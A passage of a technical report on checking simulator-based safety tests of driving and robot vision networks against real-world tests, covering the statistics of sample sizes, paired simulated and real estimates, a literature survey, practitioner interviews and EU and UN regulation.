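| Share of simulated failures that are real | 90% | 13% |
| Share of real failures found | 11% | 80% |

Both columns use the same simulator. An engineer who measured 90% before fine-tuning and assumed that figure still applied afterwards would be badly wrong.

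None of the studies above measured this change directly, because none ran the same network before and after fine-tuning in both worlds. They offer only hints:

- The DAVE-2 that learned from real images alone raised false alarms in the hard scenario, as one would expect. But it also passed in simulation and failed in the new room, so training on real images does not rule out false confidence.
- Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of real video with similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the two differed by less than 2.5° in at least 95% of pairs. For Chauffeur, it did so in only 66%, and in all the other pairs the error was larger on the simulated images. The team suggests that Chauffeur had become too dependent on the texture of real images. All three networks had the same training data, so a network's design seems to matter as well as its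 training.
- Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy for each world, so their results can't separate the effect of the training images from the effect of the test.
- Biagiola and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each network to drive in all the simulators they used, including the twin. This should reduce needless failures, but they designed the experiment to compare simulators and not training routes.

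A direct experiment would be affordable with a model car:

1. Choose 40 scenarios in advance, from easy to hard, without using either world's failures to select them.
2. Train a network in the simulator and save it. Fine-tune one copy on real images alone and another on a mix of real and simulator images.
3. Run all three versions five times on every scenario, both in simulation and on the real car.
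4. For each version, count the false alarms and the missed failures.

This requires 600 physical runs, which would take 50 hours at the five minutes Stocco and colleagues allowed for each test.

If the copy fine-tuned on real images passes on the road but fails in simulation, where the original and the mixed copy both pass, forgetting is the likely cause of its false alarms. If the original passes in simulation but fails on the road, while both copies pass in both settings, its simulated passes gave false confidence that fine-tuning removed. If all three networks' simulated results differ from their road results in the same scenarios, the training route isn't the problem, and the team should examine the simulator.

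Until developers have run the same tests in simulation and in the physical world for their own network, they should run the simulated tests on the fine-tuned version they intend to release, even if the simulator-trained version passes more of them. They should then repeat some of the passes as well as the failures with a physical car.

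## How many real images a safety claim needs

A developer checking simulated results against reality has to decide how many real tests are enough. Real images are scarce, and an image used to fine-tune the network or choose a version of it is no longer available for testing.

### Dividing the real images

Suppose a developer has 1,000 independent photographs and wants to state a limit that the failure rate very probably stays below. More training photographs lower the failure rate, while more test photographs bring the limit closer to it. In this invented example, the network fails on 10% of images after training on 800 photographs, and the rate falls with the square root of their number:

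| Training photographs | Test photographs | True failure rate | Limit the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 9.2% | 17.2% |
| 900 | 100 | 9.4% | 15.2% |
| 800 | 200 | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| 700 | 300 | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 12.6% | 15.6% |
| 200 | 800 | 20.0% | 22.8% |

(The limit is the upper end of a 95% interval, assuming that the test score matches the true rate.)

The developer can claim the lowest limit by keeping 200 to 300 photographs for testing. Keeping only 50 leaves more for training and makes the network slightly better, but 50 are too few to show the improvement. The best split depends on how much each extra training photograph still helps. When extra training photographs no longer improve the network, all new ones should go to testing.

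Some developers avoid a fixed split between training and test photographs by training five networks, each on a different four fifths of the photographs, and testing each on the remaining fifth. Every photograph is then used for testing once. But the average score describes those five networks, and the developer releases a sixth, trained on all the photographs. The score is therefore useful for choosing a training method but is weaker evidence for a safety claim about the released network.

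### What a score on 500 images shows

If a network gets a share $\hat a$ of $n$ independent images right, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

For the head-pose network that scored 51.65% on 500 photographs, this gives about 47% to 56%, if the photographs are independent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

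Robot researchers often work with far fewer real tests, which are even more expensive for them. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, puts the uncertainty for a robot that succeeds half the time at about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and about ten points after a hundred. Comparing two systems takes more tests than measuring one. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each system, and even then the comparison will miss the difference one time in five. Comparing two vision networks usually takes fewer tests if both are tested on the same photographs, because a hard photograph is often hard for both.

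### When the network makes no mistakes

The formula breaks down for a perfect score. A network that gets 20 out of 20 images right would have an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate $r$ that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 independent images with no failures to claim a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 images. For 20 correct results out of 20, the rule gives an accuracy of at least 85%. *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2%, mainly because its interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the lower end.

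A network can also meet the requirement and fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake on 3,000 images. To have a 90% chance of a perfect score, it would need a failure rate of about 0.0035%. Larger tests are fairer to good networks because they can allow some failures. With 10,000 images, the developer can accept up to four failures and still claim a rate below 0.1%. The network with the 0.05% rate then has a 44% chance of passing, up from 22%.

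Developers may want to stop testing as soon as the result looks clear. But if they check an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch and stop at the first good result, they will make a wrong claim more than 5% of the time. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method for when real tests are limited. Its intervals remain valid whenever developers stop, and it uses simulator results to narrow them. The paper's demonstrations use synthetic examples.

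### Many pictures of few people

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds. If the network gets all of them right, the developer has evidence about only one driver on one short trip. The rule of three does not apply, because frames taken moments apart are nearly identical, so the network will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each person appears in $m$ of the $n$ images, the test is worth about

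$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r_c}$$

independent images. The denominator is the design effect, and $r_c$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the network's results are for images of the same person. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different people, and 1 if the network gets either all of a person's images right or none. With $r_c=0.1$, which is an assumption here, 500 images are worth:

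| People | Images of each | Design effect | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.4 | 357 |
| 20 | 25 | 3.4 | 147 |
| 5 | 100 | 10.9 | 46 |
| 1 | 500 | 50.9 | 10 |

Taking more pictures of the same people soon stops helping. With 20 people and this correlation, the effective number of images can never exceed 200, even with a million pictures.

The developer can use the last row only if they know $r_c$ from another source, since pictures of one person cannot show how much people differ. All 500 test photographs in the head-pose experiment show the same person. The interval of 47% to 56% therefore describes, at best, how the network would do on more pictures of that person in similar conditions. It is consistent with a network that scores about 51% on everyone and with one that scores anywhere from 20% to 90% depending on the driver.

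When a network makes no mistakes, a developer can apply the rule of three to the number of people tested instead of the number of images. A network that made no mistakes on any of the 20 people in BIWI could still fail the same test on up to about 14% of drivers. Road tests have the same problem, because two drives along one street on the same rainy day may not be independent either.

### Separate tests for rare conditions

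Suppose a sharply turned head in shadow appears in 0.5% of a cabin camera's images. A random sample of 3,000 images will contain about 15 examples. If the network gets all 15 right, it could still fail on up to 18% of such images, so the overall claim of a 0.1% failure rate provides little assurance about this hazard.

Engineers should therefore treat each rare condition as a separate test group with its own minimum size. To show that the network fails on less than 1% of images in one condition, they need about 300 independent images of that condition, with no failures. Collecting them at random would mean going through 60,000 images, so staging the condition is usually quicker. Engineers can then calculate an overall failure rate by weighting each group's rate by how often the condition occurs in use. Simply pooling the images would give the staged ones far too much weight.

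Testing many groups also makes it more likely that a network will pass a test by luck. If a network is just at the 1% limit in each of 20 conditions, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that it will pass at least one of them by luck. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer has to allow only a 0.25% chance of a wrong pass in each condition. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, which means about 600 images for each condition and 12,000 altogether. Few developers can collect that many images for every combination of pose, lighting and clothing, so they have to choose the groups before they know the results, based on how serious a failure would be.

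### Using simulated tests to sharpen a real estimate

Simulated tests can make a small real test more precise if engineers run some scenes both ways. Say they test a network on 200 real scenes, rerun the same 200 in the simulator, and run 10,000 more scenes in the simulator alone. They can then estimate the real failure rate as

$$\hat F = \bar F_{\text{pairs}} + w\,(\bar G_{\text{extra}} - \bar G_{\text{pairs}})$$

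where $\bar F_{\text{pairs}}$ is the real failure rate in the 200 scenes, $\bar G_{\text{pairs}}$ is the simulated rate in the same scenes, and $\bar G_{\text{extra}}$ is the simulated rate in the other 10,000. The weight $w$ sets how much the simulator counts.

For example, the network might fail in 12% of the 200 real scenes, 14% of their simulated copies and 12% of the extra simulations. The 200 scenes would then seem harder than usual, so the estimate with $w=1$ is 12% + 12% − 14% = 10%.

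Setting $w=1$ gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* to combine a small set of measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. Choosing $w$ to make the estimate as precise as possible gives an older technique, control variates. With a fixed weight, both methods are right on average even if the simulator is poor, because its bias appears in both simulated rates and cancels. How much precision they add depends on whether the network fails in the same scenes in simulation and in reality.

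Suppose the true failure rates are 10% in reality and 12% in simulation, and 8% of scenes fail in both. The variance of a single result is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ in reality and $0.12\times0.88=0.1056$ in simulation, and the covariance is $0.08-0.1\times0.12=0.068$. The standard error, which measures the typical chance error of an estimate, is $\sqrt{0.09/200}=0.0212$ for the real tests alone. For the combined estimate with $w=1$, it is

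$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09+0.1056-2\times0.068}{200}+\frac{0.1056}{10{,}000}} = 0.0176$$

Real tests alone would need about 292 scenes to be that precise. The table also shows what happens if failures in the two worlds are unrelated, so that only 1.2% of scenes fail in both:

| Estimate | Related: standard error | Worth in real tests | Unrelated: standard error | Worth in real tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
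| 200 real tests alone | 0.0212 | 200 | 0.0212 | 200 |
| Combined, $w=1$ | 0.0176 | 292 | 0.0314 | 91 |
| Combined, best $w$ | 0.0153 | 382 | 0.0212 | 200 |

When simulator failures and real failures are unrelated, the unweighted correction loses more than half the value of the real tests. The best weight is then zero, which ignores the simulator. In the related case, the best weight is 0.63. *PPI++* (2023) automatically adjusts prediction-powered inference to the quality of the predictions to avoid this kind of loss.

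Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the variance with the best weight:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $N$ is the number of extra simulations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results, which is 0.70 in the related case. Even with unlimited simulations, the 200 pairs would be equivalent to only about 390 real tests. The first 10,000 simulations provide nearly all of that benefit.

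Engineers must estimate the best weight from the pairs, which is risky when they have few. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) checked this by using one simulator setting in place of reality, so that they could compute the true value. The share of control-variate intervals that contained the true value could fall as they added simulations. For their own method, they used prediction-powered inference with $w=1$ and intervals that are valid for any number of tests.

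### Rare failures still need real tests

None of these methods gets around the rule of three. Every real failure either also happens in simulation or is one that the simulator misses, so

$$\text{real failure rate} \le \text{simulated failure rate} + \text{rate of missed failures}$$

Running more simulations can give a precise estimate of the first term on the right. Only real tests can reveal missed failures, and if $n$ pairs contain none, their rate could still be as high as $3/n$. Without assuming anything about the simulator, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 independent real tests to claim a failure rate below 0.1%, however many simulations it runs. Paired testing is useful for measuring moderate failure rates more precisely, for example to decide whether a network fails in 10% or 14% of hard scenes.

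### Savings in robotics and driving

Luo and colleagues tested cars and a four-legged robot, and Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up objects. These are their main results:

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, network trained on one object (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, larger network, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
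| Arm, larger network, three starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car at junctions, distance to nearest vehicle (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, speed error (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | None |

The two tests of the larger network used the same robot and simulator, yet leaving out the hardest starting position removed the whole saving. The simulator apparently reproduced the extra difficulty of that position, but could not predict which objects would cause trouble at the other three. A correlation therefore applies only to the set of scenes it was measured on, and a developer who measures it on a mix of easy and hard scenes should not expect it to hold within either group.

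The 83% for driving is from an unusually favourable case. The simulator rebuilt recorded drives and replayed them with the same driving software, so the distance to the nearest vehicle should be much the same. Safety failures can be harder to predict. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop simulations, which take less compute, to make closed-loop estimates more precise. For the average deviation from a reference path near long vehicles, the correlation was 0.79, and 350 closed-loop runs combined with the open-loop results were as precise as 715 closed-loop runs alone. For near-collisions at junctions, the correlation was only about 0.43, so the open-loop scores alone could remove at most 18% of the variance.

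When the correlation is low, engineers can train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the scene. For the four-legged robot, this raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues report that matching the new precision would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the 50 pairs used to train the model. When those are counted, the variance fell by only 6%, about as much as 13 more real tests would have achieved. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) reduce the data lost to training by using every measurement for both training and estimation, in rotation. They found that this typically works better than setting some measurements aside for training.

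A more recent robot experiment reports a larger gain, though on thin evidence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, had an arm pick up a letter-shaped block, and used 300 real trials as their reference. They then made three estimates of the success rate, each from 20 pairs, with 1,000 extra simulations:

| Network | Real trials alone | Combined with simulations | Reference |
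|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The combined estimates vary much less, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 11.5 for π0.5, and 2.9 instead of 5.8 for π0. But three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and luck probably contributed to the drop. To reliably reduce the spread from 11.5 to 2.6 points, the simulator would need a correlation with reality of at least 0.97, far above what Badithela and colleagues found for their arm.

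### The scenes have to represent real use

All these calculations assume that the pairs and the extra simulations are random samples of the scenes the system will encounter in use. Luo and colleagues point out that developers often oversample interesting or dangerous scenes. If the extra simulations are harder or easier than the pairs, the simulator's bias no longer cancels, and adding more simulations narrows the interval around a wrong estimate.

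Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition. Their real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used 3D models from a different collection. They removed models with no real counterpart, but their guarantee still depends on the two sets of objects being equally hard for the robot.

Grouping scenes by condition solves part of the problem. Engineers can make a separate estimate for each condition from its own pairs and simulations, then weight the estimates by how often each condition occurs in use. This leaves fewer pairs for each estimate, and pairs that show the same person or drive still need the design-effect correction.

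### Fresh pairs after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how well simulated and real results agree, so a correction based on pairs of these results applies only to the network that produced them. Badithela and colleagues note that the relationship between simulated and real results can vary with the network, even when the robot and simulator stay the same.

Suppose the network in the worked example fails in 10% of real scenes and 12% of simulated ones, so the correction is minus two points. The developer then trains it on its simulated failures, which cuts the simulated rate to 3% but the real rate only to 9%. Anyone who applied the old correction to the new simulations would report a failure rate of 1%, a ninth of the true figure.

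For tests on fixed images, engineers can make new pairs with little work by running the new network on the stored photographs and their simulated counterparts. If the stored photographs are no longer a held-out set, as in SEDE's retraining, the engineers need new photographs. For closed-loop tests, the vehicle has to drive the scenes again.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a procedure for testing controllers that developers keep retraining in simulation. It tests each new controller on records from a safe older one, giving more weight to records in which the older controller acted as the new one probably would. Simulator quality affects how many records the test needs, but not the test's guarantee. If the new controller fails, the developer can reuse the records to test the next candidate. Once a controller passes and replaces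 the old one, the developer discards the records and starts collecting new ones. The weighting requires controllers that choose actions with known probabilities, so it would not work for a network that gives one fixed answer per image.

Their method for handling repeated tests is more widely useful. They divide the total permitted chance of a wrong approval among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. If the total is 5% and the failure rate must be below 0.1%, the first network would need about 3,700 independent images without a failure, the second 4,800 and the third 5,500. The same images can be used for all three tests if the engineers learn only that a network was rejected, and not which images it got wrong.

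## What practitioners, published studies and safety standards say about simulator evidence

Researchers often compare simulation with reality, but they seldom report whether a vehicle that passes a test in one would pass it in the other. Practitioners consider simulators less suitable for testing perception than for testing planning and control. EU law requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to check their simulators against physical tests, and a UN regulation with similar aims could take effect in early 2027.

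### What 235 studies compared

For their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database of scientific literature for English-language work since 2018 on testing automated driving systems and on the gap between simulation and reality. The search returned 4,195 publications. They dropped 1,009 whose peer review they couldn't verify, 2,899 that didn't fit the topic and 52 surveys and similar papers, which left 235 studies.

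Of these 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Perception is the most common single aspect (84 studies), followed by the road scenario (51). Lambertenghi and colleagues also sorted the studies by more specific targets and found 56 that dealt with cameras. Thirty of these camera studies report no physical equipment, so they rely on simulation or existing recordings.

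The studies compare simulation and reality using four main groups of measures:

| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as average precision | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use measures from more than one group, and three use all four. A difference between simulated and real images affects a closed-loop test result only if it changes what the vehicle does. More realistic images may leave the braking unchanged, while a small delay can turn a pass into a collision if the car would otherwise have stopped just in time. Researchers who measure only the images can't tell these cases apart. Those who measure both images and driving can look for a link between them, but Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how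 many of the 61 studies had shown one.

Only eight of the 235 studies report how often vehicles passed their tests or how often the automated system had to disengage, while 26 report collision rates. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full table of passes and failures for both simulated and real tests, and count scenarios near the pass mark separately from routine ones. The model-car tests with corrupted images come close to doing this.

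### Real data for building and real data for checking

In a paper about simulation, "based on real-world data" can mean that the team used real data to build its method or to test whether the method works. The DESIGNATE team, for example, used real photographs to build its image translator but had no real photographs of the tested scenes to check the results against.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded the two uses separately. They divided each test into six parts: the road scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation (steering, braking and acceleration) and the computer that runs the driving software. For each part, they noted whether the method used real content, simulated content or a combination, and did the same for the reference used to evaluate the method. A simulator calibrated with real measurements still counts as simulated.

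In the methods, 12.5% of the parts were real, compared with 39% in the references. In 55 studies, the reference used a real scene, real sensing and real vehicle control, and 50 of these studies included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. In another 49, the reference used a real scene and real sensing but had no vehicle control, which is enough to support claims about detecting pedestrians but not about avoiding them.

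Another 40 studies had no reference for any part of the test. Only 13 studies reported no evaluation procedure, so at least 27 of the 40 evaluated their work without a reference that Lambertenghi and colleagues could classify. They might, for example, have shown that a system does better with the new method than without it, but that wouldn't show that the remaining gap is small enough for a safety test.

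These counts also do not show whether the real data used as the reference were independent of the real data used in the method. A team that calibrated and checked its simulator on the same recordings would count as having a real reference in the survey, just like a team that made new recordings for the check. SEDE's reuse of its test photographs was a similar weakness.

The survey covers only part of the evidence on simulator training. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded studies that aim only to train or improve a driving system without addressing how simulation differs from reality in testing. They also excluded work outside automated driving, such as studies of robot arms and head-pose cameras. None of their six families of techniques for reducing the gap between simulation and reality focuses on fine-tuning. The closest family, which is also the smallest, contains 13 studies that transfer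 driving or control behaviour from simulation to a physical vehicle.

The survey also excludes industrial reports, because it covers only work with verifiable peer review. Unsuccessful methods are probably underrepresented, as in most published research. For the last 2,074 candidates, each reviewer screened a separate share and brought doubtful cases to the others, so some of the counts could be slightly off. The survey is good evidence of what researchers choose to measure, but it can't show how often simulators are right, because a count of studies doesn't measure how well their methods worked.

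### What nine practitioners said

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for *In the Driver's Seat*, each of whom develops or tests automated driving systems at a different company. The companies are in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and six of them have more than 10,000 employees. The interviews took 45 to 75 minutes and covered how the companies test, how they decide they have tested enough, and what goes wrong. The team grouped the answers into themes that it had not fixed in advance.

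Seven of the nine were people the researchers already knew or had met through earlier projects with industry. The answers are also the practitioners' own accounts, since the researchers did not watch any tests or inspect any test records. (Johannes Betz is an author of both this study and the survey of 235 studies, so the two are not entirely independent.)

Participants thought a simulator's usefulness depends on what is being tested. One that is accurate enough to test how a car plans its route may be useless for testing its cameras. They considered perception particularly hard to test, because so many conditions affect it and its errors carry over into planning and control. Two participants named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as expensive or difficult to simulate.

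Participants said that newer rendering methods help, but that materials, reflections and objects that change shape are still hard to render. One engineer warned that critical scenarios produced by search algorithms or AI can become unrealistic. Another said realism is hard to judge in images and laser scans, which is consistent with the mixed results for image-quality measures on translated images.

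Nearly all the participants described testing first in pure simulation, then with real hardware, and then with a whole vehicle, though companies often return to an earlier stage when the software changes. Companies move tests into simulation to save money and avoid danger, and keep physical tests for effects such as communication delays. No participant described a generally accepted way to decide when there is enough evidence. One company releases its system in phases with mileage targets, while an analyst at another said it is hard to know how much road data would show that a system is mature.

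The study supports the view that camera tests need real images more than planning tests do, though nine interviews are too few to show how widely the industry shares that view. It contains no figures on how often the companies' simulated results hold true on the road.

### Developers' own checks

A developer's report comparing its simulator with road tests would be valuable evidence, especially if it gave the number of false alarms and missed failures. The managing director of a small Japanese company, interviewed by Song and colleagues, said that developers of automated driving systems rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. The survey of 235 studies can't confirm this one person's observation because it excluded industrial reports. Academic teams also share little. In the survey, 188 studies (80%) report no public code, data or other material, and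 only seven report a public dataset.

Some research papers report figures from industrial systems, such as the scores for IEE's driver-monitoring networks and the correlation that Luo and colleagues measured for replayed drives. Neither shows how many false alarms or missed failures the simulator produced. The figures also come from the teams that built or tested the systems, so they would not be independent evidence until an outside laboratory repeated the tests.

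### What EU law requires of a simulator

Car makers work with several international standards as well as the law. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a working camera meets glare that the network can't handle. The standard calls such glare a triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800 is a newer document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider ISO 21448, together with UN guidelines on virtual testing, a suitable setting for judging simulator evidence. But they leave it to future research to set measurable limits, such as how large a difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for a particular safety claim.

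Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires people who assess a vehicle's safety to be competent in ISO 21448, and it cites an earlier edition of that standard. The regulation does not apply to a cabin camera in a car that only a human can drive.

Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a road. They must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and how its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the required physical tests, and the approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of them. These include keeping the car in its lane for at least five minutes, avoiding a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h, and avoiding a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h, if these scenarios are part of the vehicle's intended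 use.

These tests give the authority some evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer alone, but they are far too few to rule out rare failures. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the vehicle remains under safe control in weather and lighting that the authority has not tested. Simulator evidence is likely to matter most for these conditions, but cameras are hard to simulate in them.

A separate part of the regulation sets out how to judge whether a simulator is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

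- what the simulator can do, and the risks of using it
- how accurately it reproduces the target data
- how sound its data and algorithms are
- what training and experience its users need
- how well it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment

The result should define the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator. The regulation also distinguishes between calibration (adjusting a model to better match a reference) and validation (determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use). This resembles the survey's distinction between building and checking. A company that reports only how well its simulator fits the data used to adjust it has described calibration, not validation.

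The manufacturer must document the data used to validate the simulator, the validation methods and the acceptance thresholds. It must also store every simulator version that produced data for certification and be able to trace the data to the version that produced them. If the simulator's lighting model changes between two test campaigns, an assessor can then tell which results came from which model. The validation data are separate from the images used to train the network.

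Much of this evidence is the manufacturer's own account, which the authority reviews. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's competence with its own. The regulation's template for the assessment report has an entry for the credibility assessment, but the shorter template for the results attached to the approval certificate does not. Someone who read only the certificate and a results sheet based on that template would not learn how well the simulator had matched physical tests.

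Until March 2026, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted that limit for cars that park themselves without a driver and added tests for them, including some with small objects placed behind curves and on ramps. It left the requirements for simulator credibility unchanged, so they may now support the approval of far more cars.

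UN rules for driver-assistance systems include an annex on the credibility of virtual testing. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written technical guidance on how to assess that credibility.

### The new UN regulation

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation on driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was not yet in force in early October. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

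UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They will also need a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life and a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Once the vehicle is on the road, they will have to monitor it and report what they find.

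A parallel UN Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries that belong to a different vehicle agreement, including the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that after the UN forum approves the text, each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of it through its national process, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't. UN approval alone would therefore not change what an American developer must do.

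The draft of this second text relies on what Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls safety assurance, instead of explicit performance figures. This helps with simulator evidence, because a fixed accuracy threshold would not suit networks with such different tasks and risks. But it leaves much to the judgment of the people who write and assess the safety case. The assessor would need to know enough to ask how many real failures the simulator missed.

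UN working groups have been preparing guidance that should help with assessing simulator evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft for a meeting in mid-September 2026. An earlier version, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers frameworks for judging simulator credibility and adds no new obligations.

### After the network changes

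Fine-tuning can change how well simulated and real results agree, so an assessor needs the network's version as well as a record of the simulator's. The assessor should ask which version of the network produced each set of results, and whether the vehicle uses that same version.

The network can change after the last round of fine-tuning. An engineer told Song and colleagues that a network can behave differently once a company has converted it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. Participants described shrinking networks with techniques such as removing some weights or storing them with fewer digits, then testing the networks again in simulation. A developer should also run the converted network on the held-out photographs, which takes little work and shows whether the accuracy measured before conversion still holds.

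Physical tests are much more expensive to repeat than simulated ones, which gives manufacturers a reason to want fewer formal approvals. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Dutch proposal to regulate AI in vehicles through how companies manage it, including their data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Companies would then not need a new approval for each model update.

The approach could make vehicles safer if it lets a company correct a dangerous failure in days instead of months. But an update that corrects one failure could cause another that nobody tests for. The safety of the approach would depend on which real and paired tests the approved process requires a company to repeat before each release.
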